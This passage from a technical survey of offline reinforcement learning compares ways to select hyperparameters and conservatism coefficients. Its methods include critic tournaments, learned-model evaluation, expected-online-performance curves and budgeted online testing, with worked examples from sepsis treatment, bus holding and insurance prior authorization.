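max over j of | average of Q_j(s, a) · (Q_i(s, a) − r − γ · Q_i(s′, π(s′))) |

The expression in parentheses is critic i's gap, which the method multiplies by critic j's value for the same state and action. Because the gap isn't squared, lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel in the average when critic i is correct. A systematic error leaves a nonzero average if another critic's values are high where the error is positive and low where it is negative, or the reverse.

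At the second step, the useless critic that predicts 0.5 for every patient has a gap of −0.5 for patients who recover and 0.5 for those who die. Multiplied by the critic's own values, these gaps average to zero, so the test misses the error. Multiplied by the correct critic's values, which are 1 for patients who recover and 0 for those who die, they average to −0.25, which exposes it. A tournament therefore works only if at least one candidate is good enough to reveal the others' mistakes.

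LSTD-Tournament's guarantee weakens as two critics become nearly proportional to each other. This is a problem in a sweep over neighboring settings, where the candidates are often very similar. The method that van der Laan and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the difference between two critics, and its guarantee doesn't weaken when the two are almost identical.

van der Laan and colleagues compared the methods on how well the selected critic estimated a policy's value. The Hopper rows are average errors in return. In the last row, an error of 1 equals the whole difference in value between the best and worst policies. The LSTD-Tournament column shows the better of its two versions in each row.

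| Test | Cases | New method, unweighted | LSTD-Tournament | Plain squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, main tests | 60 | 1.78 | 2.46 | 6.75 |
| Hopper, poor coverage | 60 | 5.26 | 6.50 | 12.02 |
| Hopper, critics from learned models | 36 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 2.56 |
| Four robots, D4RL logs | 220 | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.733 |

Both tournaments clearly beat the plain gap. Poor coverage tripled the new method's error on Hopper. On the D4RL logs the tournaments performed nearly equally, and the selected critics were wrong by about 60% of the distance from the worst policy to the best. Errors that large would make a ranking unreliable unless they were similar for all policies. The best available critic may not have been much better, since a tournament can only choose among trained critics.

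In another test, van der Laan and colleagues ran the policy under evaluation in about a tenth of the logged episodes so that the log would cover it. A version of their method that weights records by how often the policy would reach them had the lowest error in the combined results at every amount of validation data. A hospital could get such a log only by using the policy on about a tenth of its patients before evaluating it.

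None of these tests chose between policies or values of α. In the D4RL test, the 60 candidates for each policy were FQE critics with different network designs, learning rates and lengths of training. Tournaments therefore help choose the evaluator's own settings. A hospital could use a tournament to choose a network size for FQE from its own data instead of borrowing one.

### Testing policies in a learned model

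Fellows and colleagues build an approximate simulator from the log, since an accurate one would remove the need to select offline. Their first method, SOReL, starts by training an ensemble of models that each predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. Their predictions are similar where the log has plenty of data and can differ where it has little, so the ensemble approximates a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the environments that could have produced the log.

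SOReL then trains a policy on episodes simulated across the whole ensemble. The policy can use everything it has seen in an episode, so it can adapt as it learns what kind of environment it is in. SOReL estimates the policy's return by running the policy in the ensemble's different models and taking the median return. The spread of these returns indicates how reliable the estimate is.

Fellows and colleagues choose the models' settings using the *posterior information loss*, which is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions and the environment's true behavior. They proved that this loss bounds the policy's regret. To choose the settings for training the policy, they use the median predicted return.

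TOReL, the second method, extends this to other algorithms. A user trains policies with IQL or ReBRAC under various settings, and TOReL ranks the policies by a similar prediction from the tuned models. TOReL uses the models only to evaluate policies and doesn't change the original algorithm.

Developers can measure a learned model's errors on held-out records, which is an advantage over estimating returns directly. The log shows the next state after each logged action, but not what would have happened under another policy. However, a model that accurately predicts the results of logged actions may be less accurate for the actions a new policy would take.

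Average error on held-out records is a weak guide to whether a learned model can evaluate a new policy, because rare actions count for little in the average. Suppose 1% of patients receive a certain drug and 30% of them survive, but a model predicts 60%. This mistake adds about 0.0018 to the model's average divergence. Predicting 67% survival instead of 70% for all the other patients adds about 0.0020. Choosing by average error would therefore slightly favor a model with the large error about the rare drug over one with the small error about everyone else. The large error matters because a policy with too little conservatism might give the rare drug to everyone.

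Errors also accumulate over time. If a model predicts each hour correctly with 99% probability, independently of the other hours, it gets all 48 hours right only 62% of the time. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that model errors can compound over long episodes and that benchmark logs often don't cover important regions.

A user must also decide what to do when the models disagree. Suppose five models predict survival rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.95 for a bold policy, and 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83 for a cautious one. The medians are 0.83 and 0.82, so ranking by the median favors the bold policy even though two models predict survival rates of 0.50 or lower. The hospital could subtract a multiple of the spread from each median, but it would then have to choose that multiple, which is another conservatism coefficient.

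The median also depends on the prior, meaning how likely each world is judged to be before looking at the log. In the two-treatment example, b's median value is 1.5 if the hospital initially considers the two worlds equally likely, but 0.5 if it considers the second twice as likely as the first. In SOReL, the prior comes from the design of the networks and their random starting points, not from medical knowledge.

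### How well the learned models did

On the standard running-robot tasks, Fellows and colleagues found that the average absolute error of SOReL's estimates was less than a quarter of FQE's. The true returns also stayed within the range of the models' predictions once the models were tuned. These results concern SOReL's own policies. The researchers note that methods designed around the standard benchmarks can outperform SOReL on those benchmarks, which is why they also developed TOReL.

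TOReL's lead over FQE in the correlation tests described earlier, six problems to four, is weak evidence that it is better. A difference of two problems in ten could easily be chance, especially with only one training run per setting. A user also cannot tell from the log when the correlation is weak on their problem.

Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with a bandit algorithm that tunes in the environment. The bandit tries the candidate policies repeatedly and gives more trials to those that look promising. TOReL's choices were as good or better, and it used no online episodes, while the bandit needed a substantial number.

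In a simulator, that saving is only computing time, but in a hospital it could be decisive. In the earlier example with five policies, B saves 78% of patients and C saves 82%. A conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference and a 5% risk of a false positive would need about 1,600 patients on each policy. A bandit would assign fewer patients to the worse policy, but would still need many patients to determine which policy is better.

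### Which settings the tests varied

The methods have different requirements, and few of the tests were about conservatism itself.

| Method | What it needs | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|
| CQL training curves | A penalty that acts through the critic | Mostly networks and stopping times at α = 1, then α from 0 to 50 in simulation |
| Lowest and steadiest values | A short list of reasonable settings | λ at 0 or 0.0003, together with episode length |
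| BVFT | A nearly optimal critic among the candidates and strong coverage | α from 0 to 1, together with three other settings |
| IBES | A nearly correct critic and coverage of an optimal policy | The same candidates as BVFT |
| Tournaments | A good critic of the policy under evaluation | Mostly the settings of critics for a fixed policy |
| TOReL | Models that stay accurate where the policies go | Combined settings of IQL and ReBRAC |

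Varying several settings at once is realistic, but it can make choosing a coefficient look easier than it is. Suppose a third of the candidates have a learning rate so high that training fails. A method that detects only failed training will avoid the worst third, so its average regret will be well below that of random selection, even if it chooses α no better than chance.

The simulated CQL experiments are the only ones here that changed the coefficient while holding the rest of the method fixed. They cover six new values of α on two tasks, and Kumar and colleagues plot the results as curves without calculating the regret of a final choice. In RAMBO's test, which comes next closest, the rule for whether to use any pessimism matched the simulator results on eight of the 12 running-robot logs, the same number that always using pessimism would have matched.

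## Audits of how much online testing published results used

Rigter and colleagues published results for settings chosen by their offline rule next to results for settings chosen in the simulator, so readers can see how much the simulator helped. Many papers give only results for settings chosen in the simulator. Researchers train policies with several settings on each dataset, run all of them in the simulator and report the best score. Each run is an online test, but the paper may not report how many there were.

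The number of settings tested matters because the best score from many attempts tends to be higher than the best from a few, even if the methods are equally good. Suppose every setting of two methods has a true score of 50, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. If one team tries 3 settings and another tries 30, their best measured scores will average about 54 and 60. In practice, settings differ in quality, so the larger search is also more likely to find a better one.

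The grid for Peng's Q(λ) has seven values of one coefficient and eight of another, so there are 56 possible settings per dataset. A hospital that wanted the published performance might have to try 56 policies on its patients.

### Expected online performance

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) proposed replacing the single best score with a curve they call expected online performance. For each number of tests b, the curve shows the average return of the best of b policies picked at random. They adapted the calculation from research on language processing.

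To calculate it, sort the N trained policies from the lowest return, V₁, to the highest, V_N. The best of b random picks is no better than V_i only if every pick is one of the i lowest policies, which has probability (i/N)^b. Subtracting the same probability for the next policy down gives the chance that the best pick is exactly V_i:

expected best of b = Σ_i V_i · [(i/N)^b − ((i − 1)/N)^b]

For three policies with returns of 0, 50 and 100, the results are:

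| Tests | Chance the best is 0 | Chance the best is 50 | Chance the best is 100 | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50 |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 56% | 72.2 |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 70% | 83.3 |

The formula gives 83.3 instead of 100 for three tests because it allows the same policy to be tested more than once. This makes sense if the three policies stand for a much larger set of possible settings. A hospital with exactly three candidates would never test one twice, so it could expect 50, 83.3 and 100 from one, two and three tests. The last version of the formula in the paper has an extra factor of 1/N, apparently a misprint, since it would make the average of these three policies 16.7 instead of 50.

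The curve requires no new experiments, because a search already produces the scores needed to show what a method would achieve with 1, 5 or 50 tests.

### How the budget changes the winner

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to scores another team had released for every setting of several methods. The table shows average returns on Hopper.

| Method | Settings tried | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 8 tests | 30 tests |
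|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | – |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – |

These figures seem to assume that nobody tests a policy twice, because three tests of the three cloning policies always find the best one.

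With one test, behavior cloning and CQL are nearly equal. With three, cloning leads by 107. CQL's average with four tests is still slightly below cloning's best, but with 30 tests CQL leads by 653. A paper that reported only the best scores would show CQL well ahead, although a user who could run only three tests would do better with behavior cloning.

The table also shows the effect of unequal searches. BCQ's best policy returned 2,062 and CQL's best returned 770 more, but CQL had 30 settings to BCQ's 12. With eight tests each, CQL's lead falls to 405.

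To rule out this problem, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained CQL, TD3+BC and behavior cloning themselves with equal search budgets. The tasks were managing energy in buildings, trading stocks and controlling a simulated industrial plant. Behavior cloning was again competitive when only a few tests were available.

However, the first point on each curve describes a setting drawn at random from a wide range. For CQL, the range included learning rates and discount factors as well as α and the budget τ. An experienced user's first choice might be better than a random draw, so the curves may understate what CQL can do with one test.

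### When random choice rivals an offline selector

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways of choosing which policies to test. They ranked policies by FQE, by the size of the critic's one-step errors, and by how closely each policy's actions matched the logged ones. No method was best everywhere. When only a few policies were tested, picking them at random could rival the offline methods and sometimes beat all of them.

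For example, the estimates for the five hospital policies described earlier ranked policy A first, although A had the lowest actual survival rate.

| Policies tested | Best survival rate, testing by estimated rank | Best survival rate, testing at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The ranking does better than random testing only from the third test on.

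Selecting the policy whose actions best matched the logged ones often did reasonably well on the energy and industrial tasks. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov suggest that this rule adds conservatism after training. In a sweep over a conservatism coefficient, it would nearly always pick the most conservative candidate, so it would work badly unless the logged behavior is worth copying.

### Counting single episodes

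In their own experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged 100 episodes per test, which makes each test a fairly accurate measurement. Jackson and colleagues argue that the online testing budget should count episodes, because each episode uses resources and gives only a noisy result. They describe four variants of offline learning and study the one that allows online tests before deployment.

Jackson and colleagues first train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's fixed range, and record the returns of many episodes for each. They then simulate a user's search 500 times. In each search, a bandit algorithm chooses among 8 of the 20 policies, running one episode at a time. It picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the policy's average return so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the policy gets more tests. After each episode, Jackson and colleagues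 record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

They ran ten existing methods on nine D4RL datasets: three with running robots, three with a robotic hand that turns a pen, one kitchen task and two mazes. No method did well on all of them. ReBRAC was the best method at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tested neither method, so the two studies don't contradict each other about the strength of behavior cloning.

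Three methods that learn a model of the environment, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, did much worse outside locomotion. On the six datasets without running robots, they never ranked above sixth at any budget and never beat behavior cloning. The papers that introduced them had tested them only on running robots, and their settings may have been overfitted to those tasks. Apart from tuning, earlier implementations also used the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, which a hospital would have to learn from its log. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule to make their results comparable, but they advise against using it.

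Jackson and colleagues used ReBRAC in place of the part of MOPO that trains the policy. The resulting method beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets, so the learned models were not the only weakness. They also combined ReBRAC with IQL's weighted imitation. This method beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets, although it has more settings to search. More settings don't necessarily require more tests if most combinations of settings are good.

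A fixed range still reflects earlier tests. Jackson and colleagues took the ranges from the original papers, many of which had used the same benchmark. For IQL, they drew the expectile τ from 0.5 to 0.9 and the inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10, which covers every value Kostrikov and colleagues used. A hospital with a new kind of problem would not know where to set these limits.

Implementation can matter as much as settings. In Jackson and colleagues' version of CQL, the average score on the expert data for the three running robots was 2.4, while behavior cloning scored 104. The original CQL paper reported 123 for the same three robots. Such a large gap between the two CQL scores probably comes from differences in code or settings, so even a published score with a known search budget may be hard to reproduce.

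### Policies that mislead early tests

More testing sometimes made the choice worse. On Hopper's medium dataset, Jackson and colleagues found a group of ReBRAC policies, which they call distractor policies, with mediocre average returns but higher maximum returns than the best policies. While the bandit was trying each candidate for the first time, it became increasingly likely to choose a distractor.

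Suppose there are eight candidates. Four always return 80. The other four return 100 in 30% of episodes and 60 in the rest, so they average 72.

| Testing so far | Chance of choosing an erratic policy | Average true return of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One episode of one random policy | 50% | 76.0 |
| One episode of each policy | 76% | 73.9 |
| Ten episodes of each policy | 18% | 78.6 |

After one episode of each policy, there is a 76% chance that at least one erratic policy has returned 100 and looks best. Averaging ten episodes per policy mostly corrects the mistake, but it takes 80 episodes in total. Adding candidates can make the problem worse, and Jackson and colleagues found that the dip grew with the number of policies in the bandit. A user with a small budget should therefore test fewer settings and run more episodes of each.

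The problem would be severe in a hospital, where each episode is one patient who either survives or dies. If each policy has treated only a few patients, one that saves 70% will often look better than one that saves 80%.

### Spending a few tests well

A user can combine offline estimates with online tests. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) start with an FQE estimate for every policy and then decide after each episode which policy to run next. They treat the FQE estimate and each episode as noisy measurements of a policy's value, and weight each by its precision.

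For example, FQE estimated policy A's survival rate at 0.95. Suppose such estimates have a standard error of 0.2, and 14 of the first 25 patients treated under policy A survive, a rate of 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.1. Weighting each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared standard error, gives weights of 25 and 100. The combined estimate is (25 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.56) / 125 = 0.64, already close to the true value of 0.55.

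Testing one policy also provides information about similar ones. Konyushkova and colleagues measure the average difference d between the actions that two policies take in the logged states, which requires no new data. They assume the two policies' values have correlation exp(−d/l) and estimate the length l from the results. After every episode, they update the estimates for all the policies using a Gaussian process, a statistical model for this kind of correlated quantity. They next test the policy with the highest upper confidence bound.

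This should suit a sweep over a conservatism coefficient, because neighboring settings often produce similar policies. In the paper's humanoid running task, the values of policies from the same algorithm changed gradually with their distance from the behavior policy. However, the experiments varied algorithms, training length and other settings together.

In tests on 16 simulated tasks and games with 50 or 200 candidate policies, the method soon did better than either FQE alone or testing all the policies equally. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret fell to less than half of FQE's within 100 episodes. Raising the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected its results, while equal testing became much worse.

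Within these budgets, equal testing without any offline estimate did worse than FQE. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that random selection can rival FQE, but they counted an average over 100 episodes as one test, while this study counted each episode. A single episode is a much noisier test, and this study had up to 200 policies to try.

The method still depends on the quality of the offline estimates. With a budget of 50 episodes, it did worse starting from importance sampling or DICE estimates than starting with no estimates. On a real robot that stacks objects, FQE already ranked the policies very well, and the method improved on FQE within 200 evaluations. Each evaluation required five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects.

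Two later studies use the online budget to improve policies as well as to test them. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, trained 16 candidates on each of 16 running-robot datasets and allowed 160,000 steps in the simulator. On a scale where 100 is the best policy that any use of the budget could have produced, the averages were:

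| Approach | Score |
|---|---|
| Use FQE's top choice | 31.0 |
| Train FQE's top choice further with the whole budget | 36.7 |
| Test all 16 equally and use the best | 78.5 |
| Best of the 16, if known in advance | 79.0 |
| Choose which policy to train further after each round | 85.0 |

Under equal testing, each candidate ran for 10,000 steps, or about ten full episodes, which was enough to find a policy nearly as good as the best. FQE's choice was so poor that extra training barely helped. The candidates covered four algorithms, two batch sizes and two learning rates, but each algorithm kept its default conservatism settings. The study therefore shows how valuable a few tests can be, but not how well they work for choosing a coefficient.

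A follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), shifted a budget of a million steps toward policies whose returns were rising. This method scored 82.3, compared with 64.3 for training one random policy and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally. It did poorly on tasks where policies showed no progress for a long time, because it used up the budget looking for one that would improve.

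### Leaving the choice until after training

All these methods may run a harmful policy to learn that it is harmful. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their curves leave out this harm, since they record only the best policy found. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that safety controls built into the hardware will stop a dangerous run. Another option is to start with the familiar behavior and move away from it gradually.

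Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called LION for this purpose. It trains a single policy that takes a number λ from 0 to 1 as an extra input. The policy's actions come from maximizing

λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared difference from the logged behavior)

At λ = 0 the policy imitates the logged behavior, and at λ = 1 it only maximizes the rewards predicted by a learned model. Training uses many random values of λ, with extra weight on those near 0 and 1. The user can then change λ at any time without retraining.

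Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. As λ rose, returns usually climbed to a single peak and then fell. On 13 datasets, the best λ matched or beat the best earlier method. But they found the best λ by testing the policy at many values in the simulator, so this result also depends on online tests.

They also describe a rule that a plant operator could follow. The operator starts at λ = 0, raises it by 0.05 at a time, and returns to the previous value when performance first drops. They report the results for three datasets and compare them with MOPO, trained separately for each penalty setting.

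| Logged behavior | Final λ | LION's return | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Near-expert, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The final λ differs greatly between datasets, so a fixed value would not have worked as well. MOPO did worse because policies trained separately with similar penalties often behaved very differently, and an early drop stopped the search almost immediately. LION uses a single network, whose behavior changes more smoothly with λ.

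The rule required testing 21 settings on the first dataset, 6 on the second and 9 on the third, including the one that made the operator stop. These tests are safer than a bandit's because the first is close to current practice and each step is small. They still need accurate measurements. If a hospital treated 100 patients at each step and about 75% survived, a true improvement of one percentage point would look like a drop more than 40% of the time. The hospital would probably stop too early.

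LION has other limits in medicine. Swazinna and colleagues warn that imitation may be difficult when different people controlled the system at different times, as is the case with doctors. LION also relies on a learned model without a critic, so distant rewards such as survival at discharge are harder to handle. A follow-up, *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023), aims to add an autopilot that picks λ during operation, much as Hong and colleagues' method shifts between confidence levels.

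A recent paper broadens the case for deferring the choice. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that strong conservatism has a hidden drawback when a policy will keep learning after deployment. If training reduces an action's probability to nearly zero, the policy may never try it again, even if it is good. They recommend keeping uncertain actions available and preparing the policy to correct itself. This suits settings where early mistakes have minor consequences, unlike septic shock, where they can harm the patients who receive the uncertain treatment.

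### How recent papers report tuning

Some recent papers have adopted Jackson and colleagues' procedure. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method reached an 80% success rate on one ant-maze dataset after 35 evaluation episodes and 84% after 200, so most of the benefit came early. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar curve for up to 200 evaluations, and results for a version with its main settings fixed at defaults. The paper's method beat an earlier one at every evaluation budget, so its lead doesn't depend on a longer search.

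Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, count test runs among the steps used for learning. Their programs collect data and then apply an offline method to it. One version uses 100,000 of its 1.5 million steps to compare policies. They note that standard offline algorithms rarely check their policies and instead stop after a fixed number of updates.

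Other papers limit the search without reporting a curve. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on two representative tasks from each domain, with four random seeds and an intentionally small grid. This is stricter than tuning every task separately, but a user in a new domain would still need a simulator for two tasks. The bus-control study *From Observation to Intervention* goes further and ranks its settings from logged data alone. *DeFlow*, by contrast, lists separate coefficients for individual tasks.

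*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* criticizes tuning for each dataset as too optimistic and uses one configuration per domain, which it does not choose by online returns. For IQL, it uses the expectiles and inverse temperatures that Kostrikov and colleagues chose for these domains in 2021. If they found those values by running policies in the simulator, the new paper benefits from online tests that it did not run or count.

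## Applied studies where candidates could not be freely tested

When each test affects people, as in a hospital, a school or a bus network, practitioners usually choose settings from logged data or copy them from earlier work. Tang and Wiens (2021) observed in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning studies on health data fixed their settings in advance. A few later studies chose settings offline, but most checked them only in a simulator or against another estimate.

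### Ranking policies for simulated sepsis patients

Tang and Wiens used a simulator in which a policy treats sepsis with any combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The policy earns 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. They trained 96 policies on data from 10,000 simulated patients given random treatments. The policies differed in network size, learning rate and number of training rounds. They then ranked the policies using another 10,000 patients.

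FQE ranked the policies best, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Weighted importance sampling reached 0.74, a learned model of the patients 0.66, and a doubly robust estimator 0.64. Rankings based on the critics' own values or one-step errors had correlations below 0.3. Each of the four estimators usually ranked the best policy among its top five or ten.

FQE has to train a new series of networks for every candidate, while importance sampling needs only one model of the logged behavior. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to pick 24 of the 96 policies and ran FQE on those. This did at least as well as running FQE on all 96, except when the validation set had only around 500 patients.

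These candidates came from ordinary Q-learning without a conservatism coefficient, which was little needed because the random treatments covered every action. Tang and Wiens expected their approach to work for conservative methods too, if the evaluator also ruled out rare actions. The user would then have to choose how rare an action must be to be ruled out.

### Why one split can mislead

Splitting the data once into training and validation halves is reasonable with 20,000 simulated patients, but *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can fail with a few hundred.

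The example is a chain of six states with two actions in each, and a log of 200 episodes with random actions. Only one of the 64 possible action sequences earns the large reward at the end, so the log contains about three successful episodes. The candidates differ in how many steps ahead they plan, and only the one that plans to the end of the chain can learn to reach the reward. It can do so only if the training half of the log contains a successful episode, and the evaluator can credit the resulting policy with the reward only if the validation half contains one too.

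All three successful episodes land in the same half 24.6% of the time, and the selector then picks a shortsighted candidate. Putting 80% of the episodes in the training set raises this risk to about 52%, because the validation set often contains no successful episode.

Nie and colleagues recommend randomly splitting the log in half several times. For each split, the user trains every candidate on one half and evaluates it on the other. The user then picks the settings with the highest average estimate and uses them to train the final policy on the whole log. In the chain, the right candidate is chosen if more than half of the splits separate the successful episodes, so five splits reduce the risk of a wrong choice to at most 10%.

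Using more splits can't correct a log that is unrepresentative by chance. About 18% of such logs would contain at most one successful episode, so no split could put a successful episode in each half. In the earlier example with two treatments, the ten patients who received b would still average 1.5 over many random splits, even if b's true value were 0.5.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation also uses several splits, but each validation set contains only a fifth of the log. Small validation sets are a particular problem for the weighted importance sampling that Nie and colleagues used. With a single validation episode, the estimator divides the episode's weight by itself, so the estimate equals the logged return for any policy.

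The table shows the true returns of the policies each procedure selected, after retraining on the whole log. Two-fold cross-validation uses one split, with each half serving once for training and once for validation.

| Task | Episodes in log | Two-fold | Five-fold | Five random halves | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, all variables recorded | 200 | −10.26 | −20.32 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
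| Sepsis, two variables hidden | 1,000 | 0.74 | −1.92 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Mathematics tutoring | 200 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot arm, moving a can | 200 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Two robot arms, passing an object | 200 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Nie and colleagues studied a tutoring program that chooses whether to give a child encouragement, a guided prompt or a hint during a lesson on volume. They tested the selected policy in a simulator built partly from the records of about 200 children who had used an earlier version of the program, so the result depends on how well the simulator represents real children.

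Splitting the data into random halves did best on all five tasks, although only by a small margin on two. With 200 sepsis patients, the policy it selected was still far worse than the best candidate. Its advantage over a single split shrank as the number of patients grew to 5,000.

### Conservatism and the choice of evaluator

Nie and colleagues deliberately included settings that affect conservatism. For BCQ, they tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for how common an action must be in the log before the policy may use it. They combined these with three network sizes and three training lengths, which gave 27 candidates. On the log of 1,000 sepsis patients, their procedure chose a BCQ setting that did better than 94% of the others, with a return of 5.98 compared with 7.86 for the best. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the threshold.

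The choice of evaluator mattered more than the number of splits. Using weighted importance sampling to choose among 540 candidates, the procedure selected a policy with a return of 6.75. Nie and colleagues repeated the selection with eight versions of FQE that differed only in network size, learning rate and training length. The best version led to a return of 2.84, and the other seven to returns between −14 and −76.

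Tang and Wiens had found FQE the best evaluator on a version of the same simulator. The main difference between the studies is probably that Nie and colleagues hid the patients' glucose level and whether they had diabetes. FQE assumes that the recorded state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, but importance sampling does not. The logged treatments were also random in one study and chosen by a nearly optimal policy in the other. Real hospital records always omit something, so a good FQE result on fully recorded simulated patients may not carry over to real patients' records.

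Retraining on the whole log uses all the scarce data, but it leaves no records for estimating the final policy's value. It may also change how much conservatism is appropriate. In CQL's theorem, the smallest safe α is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so an α chosen on half the log could be about 1.4 times as large as needed for the full log.

### Holding buses without a penalty

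*From Observation to Intervention* has no explicit conservatism coefficient. Its policies hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, but the GPS records it uses, from Chengdu, China, contain no deliberate holds. The study therefore treats an unusually slow trip between two stops as if the bus had been held. Because traffic delays are largely random, this produces a wide range of inferred actions in similar situations.

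The method did much worse when trained on data from a simple rule for holding buses, and the resulting policies were worse than the rule itself. The researchers suggest that the rule's data covered a smaller range of states and actions. This fits the earlier evidence that methods without a penalty need a broad log.

Ranking the policies by their critics' average values gave the correlation of 0.67 described earlier. The table shows how the five highest-ranked policies performed in simulation. Headway variation is the standard deviation of the time between buses, so lower is better.

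| Policy | Headway variation (seconds) | Average hold (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1 | 125 | 15 |
| Ranked 2 | 111 | 18 |
| Ranked 3 | 117 | 17 |
| Ranked 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Ranked 5 | 113 | 44 |
| Best candidate | 96 | 28 |

Buses would run much less regularly for an operator who trusted only the first choice than for one who tried all five. The researchers suggest running the selected policies on different days and keeping the best. Testing each policy for one morning would give noisy results, but a poor holding policy does far less harm than a poor sepsis treatment.

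The correlation may also overstate how well the critics can rank good policies, because at least part of it comes from separating two groups of candidates, one of which had learned almost nothing useful. The researchers tuned the settings for their main results in the simulator. They had fitted the simulator to the GPS records and also used it to generate the training log, so the test conditions matched the log more closely than they would on a real route. They are still looking for a transit agency to run a real test.

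### An insurance policy that never stopped reading

In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) studied a case in which a conservative method learned an undesirable behavior. Insurers often require approval before a medical procedure. The program in the study looks up sections of the coverage rules one at a time, then stops so that a decision can be made. Its reward is 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each lookup.

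The log contained 2,000 synthetic requests. For CQL, Sharifullin and colleagues started with α = 1 and also tried 0.1 and 0.5, but they don't report results for each value or explain how they chose between them. They also trained policies with IQL, plain imitation and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of actions from higher-scoring episodes, while a coefficient β keeps the policy close to a policy that imitates the log. They tested all four methods on 200 further synthetic requests, using fixed rules to judge the decisions.

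| Method | Correct decisions | Average steps | Return | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 92% | 20.0 | −1.06 | −2.22 |
| Imitation | 92% | 20.0 | −1.06 | −2.41 |
| DPO | 92% | 10.6 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| IQL | 62.5% | 3.4 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

CQL and imitation both ran to the 20-step limit on every request. The simple policies that had helped produce the log took three to six steps, and their returns, about −0.2, were far higher. Strong conservatism therefore didn't bring performance back to the level in the log.

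Sharifullin and colleagues attribute CQL's failure to stop to its penalty, because each logged episode contains several lookups but only one decision to stop. But the imitation policy also never stopped, and it has no such penalty. Stopping makes up about 24% of the logged decisions, and the policy's input doesn't include how many sections it has already read. If stopping is never the most common action in any situation the policy can distinguish, a policy that always chooses the most common action will never stop. A policy that sampled actions with the log's probabilities would stop at about a quarter of its decisions.

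FQE ranked the methods correctly by return, although its estimates were too low, so an insurer could have rejected this CQL policy without the simulator. Without results for each α, we can't tell whether a smaller value would have fixed the problem. When Sharifullin and colleagues doubled the cost of each lookup, CQL's average fell to 14.9 steps, but this changed both the task and the balance between reward and penalty.

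DPO's return rose from −0.45 at β = 0.5 to −0.31 at β = 1 and −0.12 at β = 3, so more conservatism seemed to help. But the number of training rounds also rose, from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000, so longer training could explain the improvement. The best β was the largest tested, and it was chosen using simulated results.

### Matching the logged return

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst, 2025) had much less data and no simulator. The robot plays checkers and chooses a facial expression and whether to make the game harder or easier. The reward depends on the score and the player's emotions. Five people played against a robot that acted at random, which produced 232 logged steps covering 63% of possible state-action pairs.

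Chu and colleagues trained six algorithms, including CQL and BCQ, each with 48 combinations of learning rate, batch size and network design. They left CQL's α at the software library's default. At regular points in training, they compared the critic's value at the start of an episode with the average logged return, −1.36. They scored each run by its smallest gap between the two, and treated a smaller gap as better. CQL had the smallest gap, 0.23, compared with 1.44 for BCQ.

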